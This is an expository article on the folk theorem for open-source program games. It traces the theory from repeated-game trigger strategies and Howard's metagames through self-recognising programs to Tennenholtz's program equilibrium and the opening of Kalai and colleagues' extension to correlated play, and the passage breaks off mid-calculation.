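# The folk theorem for open-source games

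## Payoffs, punishments and the folk theorem for repeated games

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action such as cooperating. The program takes the other players' code as input and outputs an action, and the player cannot change it after submitting it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that, even when such a game is played only once, its equilibria can produce roughly any combination of payoffs that is possible in the underlying game and gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them to. This result is known as the folk theorem for open-source games.

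The folk theorem for open-source games takes its name and method of proof from an older theorem about games that the same players repeat forever. In those games, players keep to an agreement because anyone who breaks it can expect to be punished in later rounds.

### Games and equilibria

A game in normal form consists of a list of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. They all know the structure of the game, know that the others know it, and so on. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2016) includes this assumption in the definition. "Base game" will mean this one-shot game, as distinct from the larger games that contain it.

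A player can pick one action, which is a pure strategy, or let a random device pick among the actions with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. When strategies are mixed, players care about their expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Two players might still gain by switching together.

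An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome gives some player more without giving another player less. Equilibria can fail this test badly, and the standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

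A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game. Its first recorded play was in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

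### Which payoffs are within reach

A player's minimax payoff is what the player gets when the others choose their strategies only to hurt that player, who knows those strategies and replies as well as possible. It is the minimum, over everything the others could do, of the maximum that the player can obtain in reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability *q*, defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is always more than cooperating earns. The punisher minimizes the payoff from defecting by setting *q* to 0, so each player's minimax payoff is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection.

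That coincidence is special to games like this one. In other games the punishers may have to randomise to do their worst. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same face and loses 1 if they differ. That player can match any face the punisher commits to and win 1, but if the punisher tosses the coin, the player's expected payoff is 0. With three or more players, punishers who coordinate through a random signal that the victim cannot see may push the victim's payoff lower than punishers who randomise separately. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) mention this in a footnote to *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, but they set such punishments aside, as most of the literature on repeated games does.

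A payoff profile, which lists one payoff for each player, is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff.

The payoff profile also has to be feasible. It is feasible with independent play if the players can produce it while each randomises separately, and with correlated play if they can produce it when their actions may depend on a common random draw, such as a coin toss that they all see. Correlated play can produce every weighted average of the payoffs in the game table, a set called the convex hull, but independent play cannot always do so. For example, two friends choose between two restaurants without talking. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the first, 1 and 2 if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different ones. A shared coin toss gives them 1.5 each on average. If they toss separate coins, they sometimes end up in different places, and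 no choice of separate probabilities gives them both 1.5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical, the convex hull of the payoffs is a kite with corners (1,1), (5,0), (3,3) and (0,5). Each side joins two outcomes that differ only in one player's action, so that player can reach any point on the side by mixing while the other's action stays fixed. When both players vary their probabilities, the payoffs cover the interior as well, so independent and correlated play reach the same set of payoffs in this game.

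Individual rationality rules out every point that gives either player less than 1. The horizontal line at height 1 meets the kite at the corner (1,1) and at (13/3, 1), on the side between (5,0) and (3,3). By symmetry, the vertical line meets it at (1,1) and (1, 13/3). The remaining region is a smaller kite with corners (1,1), (13/3, 1), (3,3) and (1, 13/3), and its efficient points are the two sides that meet at (3,3). The row player's highest payoff in this region is at (13/3, 1), where the column player always cooperates and the row player defects two thirds of the time. The column player then averages 1, the same as under permanent mutual defection.

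### The theorem for repeated games

In the repeated game, the same players play the base game for infinitely many rounds, and each player sees all actions from earlier rounds. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play.

Players can value an endless stream of payoffs by its long-run average or by discounting. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, define the long-run average as the limit inferior of the averages over longer and longer stretches of play, so payoffs in any finite number of rounds don't affect the result. With discounting, a payoff *t* rounds from now is multiplied by δ^*t*, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A patient player has a δ close to 1. We can also interpret δ as the probability that there will be another round.

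Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, states that with long-run average payoffs, the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the base game. "Feasible" here includes payoffs that require correlated play. Players who lack a common random draw can take turns instead. A University of British Columbia course note defines feasible payoffs as weighted averages whose weights are fractions, and players can reproduce any such weights by cycling through the outcomes with the right frequencies. Two friends who alternate between the restaurants get 1.5 each on average.

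With discounting, the theorem needs slightly stronger conditions. Fudenberg and Maskin state that any feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium if the players discount the future little enough. Their version allows a public random draw in each round. Without this draw, the players have to approximate some profiles by switching between outcomes over time, so the theorem holds up to an arbitrarily small error.

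One half of the proof shows that no equilibrium can give any player less than their minimax payoff. In every round, a player can work out what the others' strategies prescribe given the history so far and choose the best reply. By the definition of minimax, that reply yields at least the minimax payoff in each round, and therefore on average. *The Folk Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, argues that a player who was getting less would switch to this strategy.

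The other half, later adapted to open-source games, needs a plan and a threat. In the target profile, player *i* gets *v*, which is strictly more than the minimax payoff *m*. The plan is to play the actions that produce the target in every round. The threat is that if one player deviates, all the others hold that player to *m* in every later round. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. If two players deviate in the same round, everyone ignores it, since a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

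Does it ever pay to depart? Let *g* be the most that player *i* can gain in a single round by doing so. From the next round on, the player gets at most *m* where the plan promised *v*. The present value of that loss is

(*v* − *m*)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (*v* − *m*) · δ/(1 − δ).

Departing does not pay as long as *g* is no larger than this, which rearranges to

δ ≥ *g* / (*g* + *v* − *m*).

Because *v* is greater than *m*, the right-hand side is below 1. Some discount factor below 1 therefore satisfies the condition for every player at once, and the trigger strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires *v* to be strictly greater than *m* because a player whose target equals the minimax payoff would lose nothing by being punished.

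In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each later round. The condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. No other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor, because the trigger strategy already holds a defector to the minimax payoff and no punishment can force a player below it.

Lopsided agreements require more patience. Suppose a coin toss before each round decides whether both players cooperate or the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player then averages 4 per round and the column player 1.5. The column player can still gain 2 by defecting in a round meant for mutual cooperation, but would then lose only 0.5 per round afterwards, so the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8.

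Impatient players can sometimes do a little better than defecting in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players with a discount factor below 1/2 can only defect. With the payoffs used here, two players can take turns defecting against a cooperator, and trigger strategies sustain that pattern down to a discount factor of 1/4. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up only 1 in that round and gets 5 in the next.

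Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor because it repeats the Nash equilibrium of the base game. A player who expects the other to defect in every round, whatever happens, can do no better than defect too. Sorin therefore distinguishes enabling cooperation, which repetition does, from enforcing it, which is "an altogether different requirement".

### Folklore, and punishments that punishers would carry out

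In the 1950s, several game theorists suspected that rational players would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the game went on long enough. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, explains that the idea circulated as folklore, which is how the folk theorem got its name. Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959. He proved a stronger result, which identifies the payoffs that can be sustained when groups of players may deviate together. The folk theorem is the case where every group has one member.

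The trigger proof shows that nobody wants to depart from the plan if the threat is real, but it doesn't show that the punishers would carry out the threat after a departure. Often they would prefer not to. In one of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' examples, firms in a cartel can punish a cheat by flooding the market until all profits fall to zero, including their own. A Nash equilibrium permits such threats because nobody has to carry them out in equilibrium.

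Reinhard Selten's remedy was a stricter condition called subgame perfection. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if the players followed those strategies. A threat is then credible only if the punishers would want to carry it out when the time came.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, found a simple punishment that passes this test ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). After any departure, the players switch to a Nash equilibrium of the base game and stay there. No player has a reason to abandon the punishment, since each is already playing a best response to the others. In the introduction, Friedman argued that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in such games and offered "temptation" as a substitute. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that he claimed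 only a Nash equilibrium, although his strategies are subgame perfect.

Friedman's punishment is simpler, but it supports only profiles that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the base game does. In many games that equilibrium's payoffs are well above the minimax level, so the set of supported payoffs is smaller. The restriction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is both the equilibrium and the worst punishment available. The trigger strategy from the proof above is already subgame perfect there.

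Recovering the full set in other games requires giving players a reason to carry out harsh punishments. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to do this in the 1970s for players who do not discount future payoffs. Their players punish a deviation only long enough to wipe out the gain from it, then return to the plan. Anyone who fails to punish a deviator is punished next, as is anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on.

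With discounting, this chain of punishments can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a two-player game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the victim gets 0. Making the punisher comply requires the threat of a longer punishment, and enforcing that punishment requires a still longer one. The discount factor needed rises towards 1 with each level. Any discount factor below 1 is eventually too low, because punishments in the far future count for too little.

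Their own solution for two players avoids the chain. After any departure, both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again. Both players complete the punishment because that is the quickest way back to the better payoffs. If the players are patient enough, every feasible payoff profile strictly above the minimax payoffs is then the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

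Three or more players may be unable to hold one another to their minimax payoffs at the same time, so Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward. Players who carry out a punishment permanently receive slightly more afterwards than they otherwise would. This works only if the players can vary the rewards one person at a time, which is why the theorem for three or more players assumes that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The theorem can fail without this assumption. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players choose between two actions, and all get 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. The minimax payoff is 0, since two players who choose different actions leave the third with 0. But those two also get 0, and nobody can reward them without equally rewarding the player they punished. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives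 the players less than 1/4, however patient they are. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), a follow-up by Fudenberg and Maskin, gives conditions under which requiring credible punishments rules out no equilibrium payoffs, because the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs are identical above some discount factor less than 1.

All these constructions require that no round be known in advance to be the last. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin avoided this result in long finite games by giving each player a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that the player has different payoffs that make punishing attractive.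 With two players, this approximately recovers the whole set of payoffs from the infinite game, though which payoffs appear depends on the kind of craziness assumed. A single-round game has no later round to punish in, so a threat can work only if it takes effect within the round itself.

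## The theorem for programs that read each other, 1984 to 2004

For a threat to work within a single round, a player's action has to depend on something other than the opponent's past moves. An early proposal was to let it depend on the opponent's strategy. Nigel Howard developed this idea in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality* using what he called metagames, where players choose rules for reacting to one another instead of choosing actions.

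### Reactions to reactions

Reaction rules can contradict one another or leave the outcome undecided. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. If both players promise to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the promises don't determine which one occurs.

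Nigel Howard avoided such circles by arranging the rules in levels, so that each rule reacts only to choices from the level below. At the first level of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player picks an action and the column player picks one of four rules for reacting to it: always cooperate, always defect, copy the row player, or do the opposite. Copying would give the row player a reason to cooperate, since cooperating would earn 3 and defecting only 1. But if the row player cooperates, the column player earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by copying, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome.

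At the second level, the row player picks a rule for reacting to the column player's rule. The column player has four rules, and the row player can react to each in two ways, which gives the row player 2⁴ = 16 options. One of them is to cooperate if the column player copies and to defect otherwise. If the row player picks this option and the column player copies, both cooperate and get 3. If the column player switches to any other rule, the row player defects and the column player gets at most 1. If the row player switches, the column player still copies, so the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

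A third level would let the column player react to each of those 16 options, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. The levels continue without end. In a later paper, *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Nigel Howard described cooperation as an equilibrium of the "full full metagame" and called this solution descriptive, not normative. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the complexity of his model may explain why it was rarely applied.

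The theory also does not explain how players would learn each other's rules, or what would make them follow their own. Computer programs can solve both problems, because other programs can read their text and a computer runs them without further input from the player. Programs also make the levels unnecessary. A program's text is complete before the program runs, so two programs can respond to each other's texts without circularity.

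### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, here the player's decision procedure. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore himself considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

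Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently found a program that cooperates in this setting. McAfee, of the University of Western Ontario, described it in 1984 in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard published it in 1988 in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, having learned of McAfee's result just before the paper went to print.

J. V. Howard wanted to clarify an argument that Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, since the other will then cooperate too. The argument is hard to assess because it depends on what "rational" means and on whether one player's choice can settle another's. Howard therefore replaced the rational players with programs. He imagined a tournament in which each program plays every other program once and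 receives its opponent's code as data.

His program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In his version of the game, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect enter the tournament. Each defector plays nine games of mutual defection and scores 9. Each copy of MIRROR cooperates with the other four and defects against the five defectors, so it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13. A small group of invaders in a population of MIRROR programs would score worse than the residents.

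An earlier program, entered in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tried to recognise copies of itself from its opponent's first 56 moves. A program that reads its opponent's code can recognise a copy before the first move. LaVictoire and colleagues call the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. For other games, where the agreed actions and the punishments may be more complicated, "copy-matching program" will mean any program that plays its part in an agreement if the others' code is identical to its own and punishes otherwise.

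If the rules supply only the opponent's code, a program also needs its own text to check whether the two are identical. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself.

J. V. Howard's solution was to store half of the program's text and use it twice. He first wrote the program in English, as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the other text matches the words in quotation marks and that the rest is those words again, in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes both checks.

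His appendix gives a version in BASIC with 37 numbered lines. The first 18 contain the instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as stored data, and the last reads "END". The program goes through its stored data twice. On the first pass, it compares the stored lines with the opponent's first 18 lines. On the second, it puts "DATA" in front of each stored line and compares the results with the opponent's next 18. It then checks the opponent's last line. Any mismatch means the programs are different.

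Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine. McAfee used the same technique, but he specified his program as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. A general result from that field, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, shows that the trick doesn't depend on BASIC. For every computable procedure *f* that takes two inputs, there is a program *e* such that

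*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*) for every input *x*.

Programmers can therefore write a program as if it received its own text as an extra input. For CliqueBot, *f*(*p*, *x*) is "cooperate" if *p* and *x* are the same text and "defect" otherwise. The theorem then gives a program *e* that cooperates with *x* exactly when *x* is *e*. Nakayama used a recursion theorem in the same way to prove that there are programs that recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Many later papers give each program its own text, and Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this doesn't change the results.

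J. V. Howard had two replies to the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could compare only the subroutines they use for this game and differ in everything else. Programmers could also write two different programs, each of which cooperates with the other but not with a copy of itself.

Oesterheld credits Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with extending the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a folk theorem. Rubinstein presents his version briefly in section 10.4 of his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* and leaves the proof as an exercise. It covers two-player games in which the players do not randomise. Two programs can sustain a pair of actions if each player has a single action that prevents the other from getting more than that pair provides. No pair of actions in matching pennies meets this condition,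 because a player has to randomise to punish the other. Covering such games requires programs that can randomise.

### Programs that run each other

Instead of comparing texts, a program could predict the opponent's action by running the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and then choose its own action. But if the opponent's program uses the same method, each run starts another, and neither program ever reaches an answer.

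The rules can't exclude exactly the programs that never finish, because no general procedure can identify them. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the question of whether a given program will finish is now known as the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program *Q* that takes the text of any program and runs the tester to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. If the tester outputs yes, *Q* runs forever. If it outputs no, *Q* stops. When *Q* is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halts if the tester predicts that it won't. The tester is wrong about *Q* in both cases, so no such tester can exist.

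The designer of a program game therefore needs another way to handle programs that fail to halt. Oesterheld allows for a default action, such as defection, in that case. J. V. Howard limits the time or number of steps each program may take.

A limit of this kind can favour programs on faster computers. If a fast program has time to simulate a slow one, it can cooperate exactly when it predicts that the slow one will. J. V. Howard called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT and identified it as a strategy from the first level of Nigel Howard's metagames. A slow program does best to cooperate with it, because it gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the rules require only that programs halt eventually, a program can simulate its opponent for *N* steps and defect if the simulation hasn't finished by then. Whatever *N* is, another program can simulate for more steps, so no program can predict all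 the others.

Copy-matching programs avoid the problem because they compare the opponent's code with their own without running it, and comparing two finite texts always ends.

### Tennenholtz's model

Tennenholtz based his whole model in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) on this kind of comparison. He started from John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer, which describes a program both as a set of instructions and as a file that programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both benefit if both do it, but each would prefer to keep their own space private while the other's is open, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gives a program to a shared computer, which runs the two programs to determine what their owners do.

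The general model starts from any base game with *n* players and finitely many actions. Each player submits a program in an agreed language, for which Tennenholtz gives a formal grammar. A program can store a mixed strategy in a variable, compare two items, and choose between instructions based on the result. It ends with the command DO, followed by a mixed strategy for its owner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DO(1, 0) means cooperate, DO(0, 1) means defect, and DO(1/2, 1/2) means choose either action with equal probability.

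The language also has built-in names for the programs and players. P1 to P*n* are the texts of the players' programs. MY PROGRAM is the text of the program that contains the phrase, and MY INDEX is the number of the player who submitted that program. A program in this language can therefore refer to its own text without J. V. Howard's technique for reconstructing it.

The language has no loops and no instruction for running another player's program, so every program halts. A program always produces an action if each of its branches leads to a valid DO command, which is easy to check. Tennenholtz gives the owner of a faulty program a payoff lower than any in the base game, so no player gains by submitting one. He notes that other languages would also work, as long as the rules require every program to reach a DO command whatever the other players submit.

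Together, the programs produce a mixed strategy for each player, and the computer draws an action from each strategy. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which the players' strategies are their programs.

The random draw takes place after the programs have read each other. This is important in games like matching pennies, where punishers have to randomise. If a punisher's program contains the command DO(1/2, 1/2), the opponent's program can read the probabilities, but the action hasn't been drawn yet, so the opponent's expected payoff is still 0.

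Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 states that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. He uses a program that cooperates (DO(1, 0)) if the two players' program texts are identical (P1 = P2) and defects (DO(0, 1)) otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1.

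### One program for every player

Theorem 2 extends this to any base game. For every individually rational strategy profile, there is a program equilibrium in which the players play it. Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs from program equilibria are exactly the individually rational payoffs that are feasible with independent play.

The players generally have different roles in an agreement, and different ones again in each punishment, but the method requires them all to submit the same text. Tennenholtz's program therefore contains every player's instructions, and each copy uses MY INDEX to find the ones for its owner.

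For every pair of different players *i* and *j*, the program first sets the variable X(*i*, *j*) to the mixed strategy that player *j* uses to punish player *i*. With three players, for example, players 2 and 3 hold player 1 to the minimax payoff by playing X(1, 2) and X(1, 3).

The next lines store the agreement. X(1, 1) holds player 1's strategy in the target profile, X(2, 2) holds player 2's, and so on up to X(*n*, *n*). The program now contains *n*² strategies, *n* for the agreement and the rest for punishments.

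The program then compares texts, starting with player 1's. If its owner is not player 1 and P1 differs from MY PROGRAM, it plays X(1, MY INDEX), which is its owner's part in punishing player 1, and stops. Otherwise it runs the same test for player 2, then player 3, and so on. The check on the owner is unnecessary, since a program's text always matches itself.

If the program finds no mismatch, it reaches its last command, DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX)), and plays its owner's part in the agreement.

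The order of the tests determines which player the others punish if several players deviate. Suppose there are five players and players 2 and 4 submit other programs. The programs of players 1, 3 and 5 reach the test for player 2 first, so they all punish player 2. The theorem doesn't depend on this order, since it concerns only deviations by a single player.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose a target profile gives each player *i* an expected payoff *v* that is at least their minimax payoff *m*. If all players submit the program for this target, the texts match and everyone plays their part of the profile, so player *i* gets *v*.

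Suppose player *i* submits a different program while the others keep to the original. The others' copies detect the mismatch and punish player *i* by playing the minimax strategies against it. Whatever the new program does, player *i* therefore gets at most *m*. Since *m* is no more than *v*, no player gains by deviating, so the programs form an equilibrium.

The agreement may give a player exactly the minimax payoff, whereas the theorem for discounted repeated games requires more. The punishment applies to the same move as the deviation, so there is no earlier gain for the punishment to cancel out.

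Tennenholtz spells out only this half of the proof. The two sets of payoffs coincide only if program equilibria also produce no other payoffs.

Every equilibrium payoff is feasible. The programs output one mixed strategy for each player, and the computer draws from each separately, so the players could always achieve the same result by independent play in the base game.

To see that every equilibrium payoff is individually rational, suppose that some set of programs gives player *i* less than *m*. In Tennenholtz's language, the other programs can use player *i*'s text only to test whether it is identical to another text. If player *i* submits a text that no other player has submitted, every comparison with another player's program comes out as "different", whatever the new text contains. The other programs therefore respond to every such text with the same combination of mixed strategies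 *s*.

Player *i* can work out *s* in advance, find a best reply *a*, and switch to a program containing only the command DO(*a*). If another player has already submitted the same text, player *i* can make it unique by adding a line that has no effect, such as one that stores a value in an unused variable. The new program earns the most that player *i* can get against *s*, which is at least *m* by the definition of minimax. Player *i* would have gained by switching, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

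This argument relies on the simplicity of the language. In a richer language, the other programs could analyse player *i*'s new program, work out which mixed strategy it will play and choose the most damaging response. With two players, the conclusion still holds in any language. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that secures at least the minimax payoff against anything the opponent does, so player *i* can safely deviate to a program that always plays that strategy. With three or more players, the payoff that a player can secure in this way may be lower than *m*.

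Theorem 2 doesn't cover agreements that need a common random draw, such as the two friends' coin toss to choose between restaurants. Tennenholtz left them for later work.

He also mentions that a computer can store probabilities only to limited precision. With *k* binary digits, the error can be as large as 2^−*k*. He suggests that the results can be adapted to this limit but does not give the details.

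### An unequal agreement

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose that the target is for player 1 to cooperate with probability 1/2 and for player 2 always to cooperate. The expected payoffs are

player 1: ½ · 3 + ½ · 5 = 4,

player 2: ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5.

Both numbers are above the minimax payoff of 1, so Theorem 2 applies. In a slightly simplified notation, both players submit this program:

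```
X(1,2) := (0, 1)
X(2,1) := (0, 1)
X(1,1) := (1/2, 1/2)
X(2,2) := (1, 0)
IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 AND P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(1, MY INDEX)), STOP
IF MY INDEX ≠ 2 AND P2 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(2, MY INDEX)), STOP
DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX))
```

The first two lines store the punishments, which are to defect. The next two store the agreement. When both players submit the program, neither copy finds a mismatch, so both reach the last line. Player 1's copy plays X(1, 1) and tosses a coin, while Player 2's copy plays X(2, 2) and cooperates.

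Player 2 has the more obvious reason to be dissatisfied. Defecting against an opponent who cooperates half the time would earn ½ · 5 + ½ · 1 = 3, twice the 1.5 that player 2 gets under the agreement. But player 2 can defect only by submitting a different text, and player 1's program then defects with certainty, so player 2 gets 1. The one-line program DO(1, 0) would do even worse. It does what the agreement requires of player 2, but its text is different, so player 1's program defects and player 2 gets 0.

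Player 1 is in a similar position. Always defecting against a cooperator would earn 5, but player 2's program responds to the changed text by defecting, so player 1 would get at most 1 instead of 4.

The agreement can be even more unequal, up to (13/3, 1), where player 1 cooperates with probability 1/3. The programs are still in equilibrium there because player 2 would gain nothing by deviating. If player 1 cooperates with probability 0.3, player 2 gets only 0.9 and would do better by submitting a program that always defects, which earns at least 1 whatever player 1's program does.

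Rounding can matter in the boundary case. A computer with eight binary digits can't store 1/3 exactly, and the nearest values it can store are 85/256 and 86/256. With 85/256, player 2 gets about 0.996 and would rather defect, but with 86/256, player 2 gets about 1.008 and the equilibrium holds.

The players can reach every point in the smaller kite of feasible and individually rational payoffs, apart from such rounding, by changing the two strategies that describe the agreement. These points include mutual defection, since neither player gains by changing programs if both submit programs that always defect. The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. If player 1 submits the program for (4, 1.5) and player 2 submits the one for (3, 3), the texts differ, so both players get 1.

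### What the assumptions do

The players submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can impose an agreement by moving first. If player 1 submitted first and player 2 could read the program before replying, player 1 could choose the program for an agreement in which player 1 cooperates with probability 0.34 and player 2 always cooperates. Player 2 would get 1.02 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so player 2 would copy and player 1 would get 4.32. Simultaneous submission also means that each player has to write a program before seeing the other's, so they can submit the same text only if they already expect the same agreement.

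The text that each program reads must also be the text that the computer runs for the other player. If player 2 could display a copy of CliqueBot while running a program that always defects, player 1 would cooperate and get 0, and player 2 would get 5.

The equilibrium can survive occasional errors in recognizing copies. Suppose that a changed program passes as a copy with probability *e*, while true copies always pass. A player who abandons mutual cooperation and defects then gets 5*e* + 1 · (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e* on average, which is no more than the 3 from cooperating if *e* is at most 1/2. The limit is lower for the (4, 1.5) agreement. If player 2 defects, it gets 3 when the change goes unnoticed and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 2*e*. This is no more than the 1.5 from keeping to the agreement only if *e* is at most 1/4.

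J. V. Howard compared his program with the green-beard effect in biology, in which a hypothetical gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them help others who have the label. A mutant that had the beard but didn't help anyone could exploit the rest. In Howard's tournament, the code that produces the behaviour is itself the label, so a program can't keep the label and change the behaviour. This protection lasts only as long as nobody can falsify the code.

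The theorem also assumes that players can't override what their programs decide. Tennenholtz points out that the computer only has to determine which strategies the programs select and need not have the authority to carry them out. Something else may then have to make the players follow them. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma could choose again after their programs had agreed to cooperate, each would gain by defecting, so both would defect and get 1. Binding execution also makes threats effective when carrying them out would hurt the punisher. For example, a cartel firm's program would flood the market even if the firm would rather back down.

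Requiring identical text lets the programs detect every deviation without predicting what a deviator will do. A computer can always check whether two texts are the same, but it can't always determine whether two differently written programs would behave the same way, because a general method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. However, a copy-matching program treats even differences that don't affect behaviour as deviations. J. V. Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of his program, and to the stored copy of that line, would produce a second program that recognises its own copies but defects against the original.

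## Reaching the full set of payoffs, 2007 to 2010

Tennenholtz's theorem covers the payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leaves nothing out, but in other games it leaves out a great deal. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game they call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
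| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, presents an almost identical game as two firms deciding whether to enter a market. The market is worth much more to one firm alone than to two firms that share it.

Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does. Fighting earns 2 instead of 0 if the other player fights, and 10 instead of 0 if the other relinquishes. Mutual fighting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Fighting is also the most harmful thing a player can do to the other, who can still earn 2 by fighting back, so each player's minimax payoff is 2.

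With correlated play, the feasible payoffs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The individually rational payoffs form a smaller triangle inside it, with corners (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8). Its efficient points lie on the side from (8, 2) to (2, 8), where the two payoffs add up to 10. If a fair coin decides which player relinquishes, each gets 5 on average.

Independent play can't produce this result. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are diagonally opposite in the table, so moving from one to the other requires both players to change their actions at the same moment. Suppose that player 1 fights with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, independently. Their expected payoffs are

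player 1: 2*pq* + 10*p*(1 − *q*) = 10*p* − 8*pq*,

player 2: 2*pq* + 10*q*(1 − *p*) = 10*q* − 8*pq*.

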